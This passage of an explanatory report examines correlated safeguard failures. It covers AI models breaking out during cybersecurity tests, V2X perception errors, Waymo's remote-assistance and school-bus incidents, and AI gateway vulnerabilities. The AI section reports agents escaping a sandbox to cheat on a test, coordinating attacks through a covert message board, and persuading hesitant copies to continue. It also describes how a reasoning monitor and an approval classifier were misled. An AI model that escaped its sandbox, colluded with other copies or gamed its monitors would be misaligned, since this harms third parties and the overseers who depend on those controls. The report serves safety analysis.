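| Anthropic, an internal model | Same | Took the internet for a replica, and stopped when it recognised a real company | Anthropic, in July |
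| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Test environment left open to the internet | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Unclear, though The Information reported it first |

Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### One mistake behind two failures

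In Anthropic's cases, a single mistake weakened both the network boundary and the model's judgement. The testers believed the environment was sealed, so they overlooked the open connection and told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. A model that trusted the prompt had reason to treat every system it reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

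Anthropic revised that view in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. In one test, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with more signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated that the system was on the public internet. The false prompt therefore only partly explains the model's behavior.

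The test environment contributed in other ways too. None of the prompts told Claude which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 run with a notice on the target forbidding access, the model contacted the real site in about 23% of replays, down from about 69% without the notice. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable, but a fault in the harness stopped the quit command from working, and the model tried to quit seven more times.

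Anthropic names the testing company Irregular in the July report, and Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The errors may have been different, but a shared contractor can expose two developers to the same fault even if their models have nothing in common. *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* (Shepparton News) reports that Meta said it was investigating. Meta's short public statement describes what the model did but not how it reasoned, so the case adds little evidence about the model's judgement.

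### Agents that found their own way out

Unlike Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI had not left its test network open (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Agents in the test environment could install software through an internal package service, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Agents that got stuck began to look for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

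In this case, the boundary failed because the model's restraint had failed. An agent that keeps trying after it is blocked may spend days searching for a hole in the boundary that an agent that gave up would never find. The two safeguards can therefore fail together even if different people built them and they share no mistakes. A miss rate measured with agents that don't search for holes would be far too low an estimate for agents that do.

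The package service was also a common cause of failure. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the service gave them a way around both restrictions. Agents used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack.

One agent paused because its instructions didn't seem to cover attacking a real company, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the attack continued. The judgements of hundreds of copies of a model aren't independent, especially if the copies can persuade one another.

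These findings come partly from outsiders, who had limited access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises and covers events from 26 June to 13 July.

### Warnings that people missed

People had several chances to stop the OpenAI agents. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an alert on 27 June led staff to a test whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the breakdown hadn't understood the significance of the messages.

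Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day.

OpenAI has software read its models' reasoning in many training runs, but did not do so in these tests. It later found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

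Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Both views are reasonable because the incidents differed. Claude used an open connection, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the barrier itself.

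### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

Anthropic later tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One of them, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews a model's reasoning and actions after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic withheld the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

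The similarity between two Claude models can't explain most of that difference, since the monitor was the same both times. The main problem was shared evidence, because the monitor judged Mythos 5 partly on the model's own mistaken account of its situation.

However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake. In the internal model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the reasoning had not identified the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate when either version raises an alarm. That would cost more and produce more false alarms, but a misleading account in the reasoning could no longer keep both versions from raising an alarm.

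A fresh copy of the same model can also be a useful check. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions one at a time, without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. This qualifies the lesson from Kim and colleagues, because withholding the agent's own account from a monitor may sometimes do more to make it independent than changing the supplier does.

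The approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests this is because the internal model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. If so, the label "exercise" would have weakened both the classifier and the model's own caution.

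### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The developers had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents the company tested, but also the exercises themselves. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. Ordinary users therefore have protection that these tests lacked. In a letter to Meta, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorises reduced safeguards during testing.

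The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 are even weaker evidence about whether the two safeguards fail together. The tests deliberately allowed internet access, so there was no network block that could have failed alongside the model's judgement.

Selection is a bigger problem, because a developer has little reason to announce that a network block worked or that a model declined to attack a stranger. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, but the public knows this only because the agent then found another way. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which the model broke into real systems. Dividing six by 141,006 wouldn't give the model's failure rate, because the review included every run that might have had internet access, whether or not the model came across a real target.

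Suppose that in 10,000 tests the boundary fails 100 times and the model's judgement fails 100 times. Both might fail in the same test once, as expected if the failures are independent. If they fail together 31 times, their correlation ρ is about 0.3. Telling these cases apart requires both a list of break-ins and a count of how often each safeguard failed alone.

Anthropic's later simulations roughly indicate how often a model's judgement fails once the boundary is open. In an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that their surroundings were fake.

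A developer could measure the correlation directly by giving the same attacks to both safeguards and recording which attacks each one misses. In normal operation, once the first safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns whether the second would have caught it. If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks, both should miss about 10 out of 1,000 test attacks when their failures are independent and about 37 when ρ is 0.3, a difference large enough to detect.

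## What happens when the external system is wrong or compromised

If two safeguards miss the same hazard, the agent is no worse off than it would be with neither. But an external system can cause harm that would not have happened without it. For example, a car that was driving safely may brake hard because a roadside camera mistakenly reported a pedestrian. Engineers disagree about how often external systems make a sound agent worse.

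The harm depends on how the external system fails. If it sends false information, it usually misleads the few agents that receive it. If its information arrives late or not at all, the agents waiting for it can get stuck, as when a slow control room strands a fleet. If an attacker takes it over, the attacker can steal secrets it holds, such as the passwords in a gateway.

### Errors that shared data adds

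*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares what a car detects alone with what it detects in the same scene after adding data from outside the car. An error is "misleading" if the car alone was right and the shared data made it wrong, and "miscorrected" if the car alone was wrong and the shared data didn't correct it. In either case, the car may miss an object, misplace it or detect one that doesn't exist.

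Only misleading errors count against the outside system in this dispute, because the car would have made the miscorrected ones anyway. Miscorrected errors were more common than misleading ones in most of the set-ups that Guo and colleagues tested on stored simulated scenes. V2X-ViT, a system that shares neural-network features, averaged 0.2 misleading errors and 0.9 miscorrected ones per frame when every vehicle used LiDAR.

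The stage at which vehicles share data affects which errors the sharing adds. With LiDAR, the system that shared finished detections lost almost none of the objects that the car had found by itself (0.0 per frame, rounded to the nearest tenth). But it added 1.1 phantom objects per frame, compared with at most 0.3 for the other five systems.

### Nineteen routes

Guo and colleagues then let the software drive in a simulator. Of 32 routes, they kept only those that the software completed without a violation when it had perfect information, so they could attribute any crash to perception errors. A new roadside unit appeared every five seconds, 12 metres ahead of the car, so the units were far closer together than any city would install them.

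The car alone collided on 36.8% of routes and V2X-ViT, which drove best overall, on 26.3%. When messages arrived 0.5 to 1 second late, V2X-ViT's figure rose to 42.1%. The paper's conclusion refers to 32 test routes, but these percentages can't come from 32. They match seven, five and eight collisions on 19 routes, and so do the rest of the published collision rates:

| Perception | Routes with a collision, normal messages | Late messages | Errors in the sender's position |
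|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shared raw data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Shared detections | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| F-Cooper (shared features) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| V2X-ViT (shared features) | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The finding that late help was worse than no help therefore rests on one extra collision. Even the rise from five to eight could easily be chance. If delay made no difference and three routes happened to change outcome, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. Late messages and position errors each raised the average number of collisions across the four cooperative systems from 5.25 to 6.75, still slightly below the seven the car had alone. The delay was also severe, at least six times the average that Yang and colleagues measured over a 5G network.

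The error counts are more informative because each route contains many frames. On V2X-ViT's routes that ended in a violation, late messages raised the average number of misleading errors in the last ten seconds from about 31 to 65, while miscorrected errors barely changed, from 173 to 177. Most of the extra errors were phantom objects. Routes without a violation had a similar pattern. Late data clearly caused some errors where the car had been right, but 19 routes are too few to show how many crashes that causes.

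Two of the crashes show the difference between the kinds of error. In one, late data caused the software to miss a vehicle crossing a junction, but Guo and colleagues classify this as a miscorrected error, meaning the car alone would have missed the vehicle too. In the other, the car had located a pedestrian correctly, by their classification, but a position error misplaced the pedestrian and the car failed to slow down in time.

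### Ghost vehicles without an attacker

Honest senders can also create phantoms. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a motorway on which half the vehicles shared their detections. Within 50 metres, a car using only its own sensors placed 71% of other vehicles to within 5 metres of their true position, compared with about 98% when it had accurate shared data. When the sensors were much noisier, the figures fell to 50% without sharing and about 75% with it, so sharing still helped.

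However, the shared data produced "ghost vehicles", which can appear when two senders report the same car a few metres apart and the software treats the reports as two cars. Ordinary satellite positioning errors added about one ghost per 50-metre band of distance, which would hold about six real vehicles at this traffic density. Noisy sensors added about four per band. A ghost in the next lane may do no harm, but one directly ahead could make the car brake.

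Lost messages mattered less, because between three and four vehicles typically reported the same object. Only 35% of messages from 500 metres away arrived, but the losses lowered the share of vehicles detected at that distance by only about 8%. A single roadside unit at a blind junction doesn't have this backup.

### How a car checks what it receives

V2X senders sign their messages with a digital key, and a certificate shows that the key belongs to an authorised device. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) explains that this keeps out attackers without a key, but that an attacker can also tamper with a vehicle that has one. A roadside unit with a faulty camera can also send false information with a valid signature. ETSI's European standard *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026)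 therefore uses "misbehaviour" for false or misleading messages from valid senders, whether deliberate or accidental.

The receiving car looks for misbehaviour with plausibility checks, which can compare a message with the laws of physics, a map or the car's own sensor data. If a roadside unit reports a stopped truck 30 metres ahead and the car's LiDAR shows an empty lane, the car has reason to doubt the report. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) also proposes checking whether the sender's sensors could have reached the object.

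These checks run in the car, so they are built-in safeguards against a faulty external system. They work worst where outside help is most valuable. The car can check a report that the lane ahead is empty, but it can't check a roadside camera's report of a child behind a parked van, because its own sensors can't see there. It can still slow down until they can, though this wastes some time if the report is false.

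A car that detects misbehaviour can also report it. Under ETSI's standard, it signs a report, attaches the suspicious message as evidence and sends both to a Misbehaviour Authority, which can revoke the sender's certificate. The standard describes reporting as "not a real time process", and a car may upload its report hours later from a garage or a home Wi-Fi network. Revocation therefore comes too late to protect the car that received the false message, but it protects other drivers later.

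The standard doesn't cover how the car itself should react to a suspicious message. It has report formats for messages in which senders describe their own movements or warn of hazards, but none specific to shared lists of detected objects, which are what a roadside camera sends. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* had already pointed out in 2021 that such lists need their own checks.

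### Catching one lie among many true reports

An attacker could report twenty vehicles correctly and leave out the one about to cross the car's path. A defence that averages a sender's reliability over all its reports would still trust that sender. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SABER, that keeps a separate score for each suspicious pairing of a sender and an object. SABER checks the sender's reports against evidence from other senders, and the lowest score limits how far it trusts any of that sender's reports.

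Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 simulated cases, each with three to five connected vehicles. One vehicle behaved honestly for ten frames and then lied for ten. When the vehicles shared finished detections and the attacker lied about a single object, the results were as follows, with MATE, an earlier system that pools its evidence, for comparison:

| Attack | System | Attackers caught | Honest senders flagged |
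|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Hiding a real object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Inventing an object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |
| Inventing an object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |

SABER did worse when the vehicles shared neural-network features, catching 49% to 88% of attackers who targeted one object. The lowest figures are partly due to attacks that failed to change the target and so left little to detect.

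Before the attacks began, SABER flagged up to 1.5% of honest senders. At that rate, if one sender in 1,000 is lying about an object, a check of all 1,000 would probably catch the liar but also flag about 15 honest senders. An authority that revoked certificates after a single alarm would mostly revoke those of honest senders. Ignoring an honest sender can also deprive the car of useful data, as when the filters in Zhao and colleagues' tests did more damage than the bad data.

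SABER may miss a false report that lasts only one or two frames. It also can't check a report unless another honest sender can see the same area, and if only one can, it may be unable to tell which of the two reports is false. A roadside unit at a blind corner may often be the only sender that can see around the corner, so SABER would add little there.

Detection rates also don't show how many crashes a defence prevents. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) notes that F2MD, an earlier test framework, measures detection and reporting rather than how the vehicle moves. Liu and colleagues simulated a left turn in which an attacker kept hiding an oncoming vehicle, and the car crashed, but the simulation illustrates the danger without measuring how well SABER prevents it.

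A carmaker can limit the damage from false reports, without identifying who sent them, by letting outside reports add objects to the car's model of its surroundings but never remove any that its own sensors detect. An attacker then can't hide a detected vehicle but can still report one that doesn't exist. The car will therefore sometimes brake for nothing, which is usually safer than driving into something real but can cause a rear-end collision.

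### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

Outside help can cause problems when it comes late, as it did during a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for remote confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

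Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride across the city and stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose a control room can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receives five. If a power cut raises demand to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front of the queue. A control room sized for scattered requests can't handle a common cause like this power cut, which makes cars all over the city need the same help at the same time.

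According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. This is hard to do if remote assistance treats each car separately.

This is the clearest case of outside help making a capable agent worse, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals. But Waymo's account doesn't include how many cars waited, or how often a confirmation had corrected a bad decision. The company introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Some of the waiting may have prevented a collision, but it also created a risk, because a stopped car can block an ambulance.

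An engineer therefore has to choose what the agent does when no answer comes. A warehouse robot can brake when its permission to move runs out, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard. Waymo's remedy is to notify its cars of the power cut so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This shared notice replaces many separate questions and leaves more of the decision to the car, but a false notice could affect the whole fleet.

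### When the gateway is the way in

Attackers have good reason to target the software that AI agents' requests pass through, because it often holds many credentials in one place. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to hundreds of language models, poses a similar risk, although it handles requests to models rather than tools.

On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an official advisory, tells anyone who installed and ran those versions to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM may have leaked.

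LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attack on their gateway began with Trivy, a scanner they used in their build process to find security weaknesses.

The number of victims is unclear. LiteLLM's notice says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but its warning covers installations made more than five hours after the upload. NHS Digital reports that PyPI quarantined the packages after about three hours. heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* cites an estimate of 3.4 million downloads a day, which would be about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 420,000 in three hours. Both figures overstate the number of affected systems, since one system can download the software many times and many users request an older version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image pinned its components to specific versions.

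The flaw in Docker's MCP Gateway was an accident of design. The gateway starts tool servers for AI agents in containers, which are meant to isolate them from the rest of the machine. According to Docker's advisory, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), the gateway took some launch settings from a label written by whoever made the tool's software image. A malicious author could use the label to gain full control of the user's computer. The restriction that the gateway applied inside the container gave no protection, because the attacker's settings took effect as the gateway created the container.

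The flaw, CVE-2026-55887, has a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. An attacker could exploit it only if the user, or a catalogue the user relied on, referred to a malicious image. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) says that a researcher reported the flaw on 20 May 2026. Docker published its advisory on 16 June, along with a corrected version of the software that takes only descriptive information from the label. Neither advisory mentions an actual attack.

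An earlier flaw in the same gateway exposed the tools behind it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), a malicious website could manipulate the tool servers of a visitor who was using the gateway in certain network modes. The default mode was safe. Both flaws meant the gateway failed Anderson's first requirement, to be tamper-proof.

### One shared checkpoint or many separate agents

Suppose a company runs 200 AI agents. If each has its own protection, with a 2% chance of failing in a given year, about four agents will leak their credentials each year. If all 200 share a gateway with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the average falls to two leaks a year. But most years will have no leaks, and when the gateway does fail, all 200 agents will leak their credentials at once.

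On these numbers, the gateway is the better choice unless losing all 200 sets of credentials together does more than twice the damage of 200 separate leaks. It might, because staff would have to replace them all at once while the agents stood idle, much as Waymo's control room had to answer too many cars at once. However, one update can repair a shared gateway for everyone who relies on it. Separate safeguards may also fail together if all 200 agents run the same model.

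The worst outcome depends on what the compromised gateway can do. If it can only refuse requests, an attacker who controls it can block all the agents' work or let everything through, leaving the agents with only their own protection. If the gateway also holds credentials, the attacker can use them without involving any agent. Moving credentials out of the agents' reach, as Microsoft and Anthropic do, therefore makes the place that holds them a more valuable target. Microsoft's single-use placeholders don't help if an attacker takes over the proxy that exchanges them for real credentials.

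A company can reduce the damage by splitting its agents among several gateways, each with its own credentials. With four gateways of 50 agents each, one stolen set of credentials would expose only a quarter of the company. But if all four run the same software and install the same malicious update, the whole company is still compromised. Updating one gateway a few days before the others would give staff a chance to notice a malicious update, but it would leave the other gateways exposed for longer when an update fixes a known flaw.

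## Who finds a fault, who repairs it and who is legally responsible

A company can update its own gateway or take it out of service, but the people endangered by a fault inside a car usually can't repair the car or switch it off. In Austin, Texas, the school district had video of Waymo's driverless cars passing its stopped buses, but only Waymo could find out why and change the software. A year after the repair, federal investigators are still investigating whether it worked.

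### What the bus cameras recorded

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Before that, drivers of all kinds illegally passed the buses 10,000 to 12,000 times a year, compared with a little over 7,000 now.

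The cameras that record cars illegally passing Austin ISD school buses can't stop those cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software picks out likely violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and the district's police make the final decision. The police then mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

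Cameras had been recording Waymo's cars for weeks before anyone looked for a pattern. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to students getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A media report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) called it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

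The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin district to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, an assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By October the cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing the district's school buses 12 times. On 29 October the district asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

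### The fault that only Waymo could diagnose

Waymo's cars have a feature meant to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could, after this change, wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way. Video from the bus could show the car stopping and then leaving, but not why it left.

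Waymo's own monitoring had also picked up a case on the same day as the Atlanta incident. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. That was one day after the district's letter and two weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation. Outside pressure may have sped up the decision, but these dates don't prove it, and Waymo might have found the fault without the district's cameras.

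The update reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), that it had recorded 19 passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past the bus. Some of the cars in those five passings may not yet have had the update, so the passings are weak evidence that it failed.

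There is a larger gap in the record. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, but the district had counted 19 passings. The 12 citations were all from between 25 September and 14 November, and some of the other seven passings may not have led to a citation by then. But if any had a different cause, this fix would not necessarily have prevented a repeat.

### The recall and the violations that followed

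The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December but refused to suspend service. Every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the defect and the remedy on record, and NHTSA could then examine whether the remedy was adequate.

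In early December the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. By mid-January the total number of violations was 24.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of those violations happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, on a four-lane road with no central divider. A bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

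A Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and there was no crash.

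In this case the car had stopped correctly, but an outside assistant's wrong answer led it to pass the school bus illegally. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far because the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The report doesn't explain why the assistant answered wrongly. A poor video picture, a rushed assistant and a badly designed screen would each need a different repair.

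The software also let the car proceed after a single "No" from an assistant. Waymo could instead let an assistant tell a car to keep waiting, but never to pass a bus while the car's cameras detect an extended stop arm. That rule would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken arm, and it wouldn't help if the car failed to recognise the arm.

### A signal from the bus itself

A bus could also transmit its own state by radio. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that lets buses send alerts to approaching drivers inside their vehicles. If driverless cars could receive a similar message, a Waymo car wouldn't need a person in Michigan to check whether the bus's signals were on. The message might also have helped in Atlanta, if Waymo is right that the signals weren't visible to the car.

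More information from outside the cars would probably not have prevented the violations behind the recall. The cars already had the right information and had slowed or stopped for the bus. The error came afterwards, when the software gave priority to getting out of the way.

### Both investigations in December 2026

Neither federal investigation has reached a conclusion. In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

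Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because that period was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 12 buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete. If the fix halved the weekly rate, they would still have passed another 20 in the next 30 weeks of school. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, and if incidents stopped when citations did, more than 12 incidents would have happened in about 15 weeks of school, and the fix could have cut the weekly rate by no more than about a third. The public can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the totals confidential.

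The NTSB is still conducting its own investigation. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has not responded satisfactorily to several earlier ones.

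### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that comparison covers driving in general. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record with school buses was much worse than human drivers', perhaps by a factor of ten.

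Testing either claim requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus and had to wait. If each of Austin's 519 buses met 40 vehicles that had to wait on each of 175 school days, there would be about 3.6 million encounters a year. At that number, 7,000 illegal passings would be about one in every 520 encounters. Waymo's 24 passings by mid-January would match that rate if its cars had met stopped buses about 12,500 times in Austin. With 50,000 encounters, Waymo's rate would be about a quarter of other drivers' rate, and with 1,250 it would be about ten times as high.

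Waymo has said that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, Education Week (2026) reports. That figure covers several cities and is too vague to compare Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for the number of encounters for every vehicle by 20 January 2026, which would supply the figure needed for Waymo. The equivalent figure for human drivers is harder to get because the bus cameras pick out only suspected violations and leave out drivers who waited.

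The encounters also have to be comparable, since an oncoming driver with an empty lane can pass the bus but a driver stuck behind another stopped car can't. Because Waymo's claim covers only cars with the update, someone would have to separate the encounters by software version. The district's total rose by five between its November letter and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, it would have risen by about seven, so chance could easily explain the difference.

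Comparisons between cities have a similar problem. Los Angeles schools told Education Week they had no documented violations around their buses. That could reflect good driving, but a district without cameras on its buses might miss most violations. Koopman thinks most reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras.

### Auditing traffic from the roadside

A LiDAR unit beside the road can supply some of the missing counts because it records the cars that stop as well as those that don't. An auditor uses it to record the position of each vehicle and pedestrian several times a second, then calculates how close any two of them came to a collision. One common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a child steps off a patch of road at 10.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 11.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.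 Another measure, time to collision, is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction.

Equipment that isn't good enough to control a car can still be good enough for an audit. A one-second delay makes a message useless for braking but doesn't affect a report read next month. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, a half-metre error in position changes the post-encroachment time by only 0.05 seconds. An audit can also include every car, not just the few that can receive warnings, because the cars don't need radios.

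LiDAR can't detect whether a bus's red lights are flashing or read a number plate. To compare Waymo's cars with others, an auditor would also need a camera or Waymo's own location records. Near misses are only a rough guide to crashes, since a cautious driver and a careless one can both pass a pedestrian with 1.2 seconds to spare. Like the bus cameras, a roadside audit may reveal a dangerous pattern without showing which part of the software causes it.

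### Who could have made the cars stop

Waymo operates in Austin through a partnership with Uber, according to Education Week, but it made the driving software and owned the cars. That simplified both the repair and the question of who should get the tickets. Waymo could update the whole fleet in 12 days without customers having to do anything. But Bot Mutiny puts the fine at $300 a ticket, so 24 violations cost $7,200, which puts little pressure on a company of that size. Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that could force a fleet off the road.

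Waymo also didn't have to understand the fault before reducing the danger. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the locations in bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Waymo took this kind of step over a different problem in 2026. According to Waymo (2026), it restricted freeway driving after events around construction zones until it had found and dealt with the causes. Suspending service for eight hours a day would have cost much more, but the choice was still Waymo's, and the district could not impose it.

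NHTSA has more power. It can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer its questions, and a recall query can lead to a demand for another recall. Its December request defined the driving system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked about the role of remote assistance, so the investigation also covers mistakes made by people in a control room. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has also questioned seven self-driving companies about their use of remote assistants. Delayed answers from remote assistants had already added to congestion during the San Francisco power cut.

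### The EU AI Act: provider and deployer

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes a system and another uses it. The EU's AI Act calls the first the provider and the second the deployer. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

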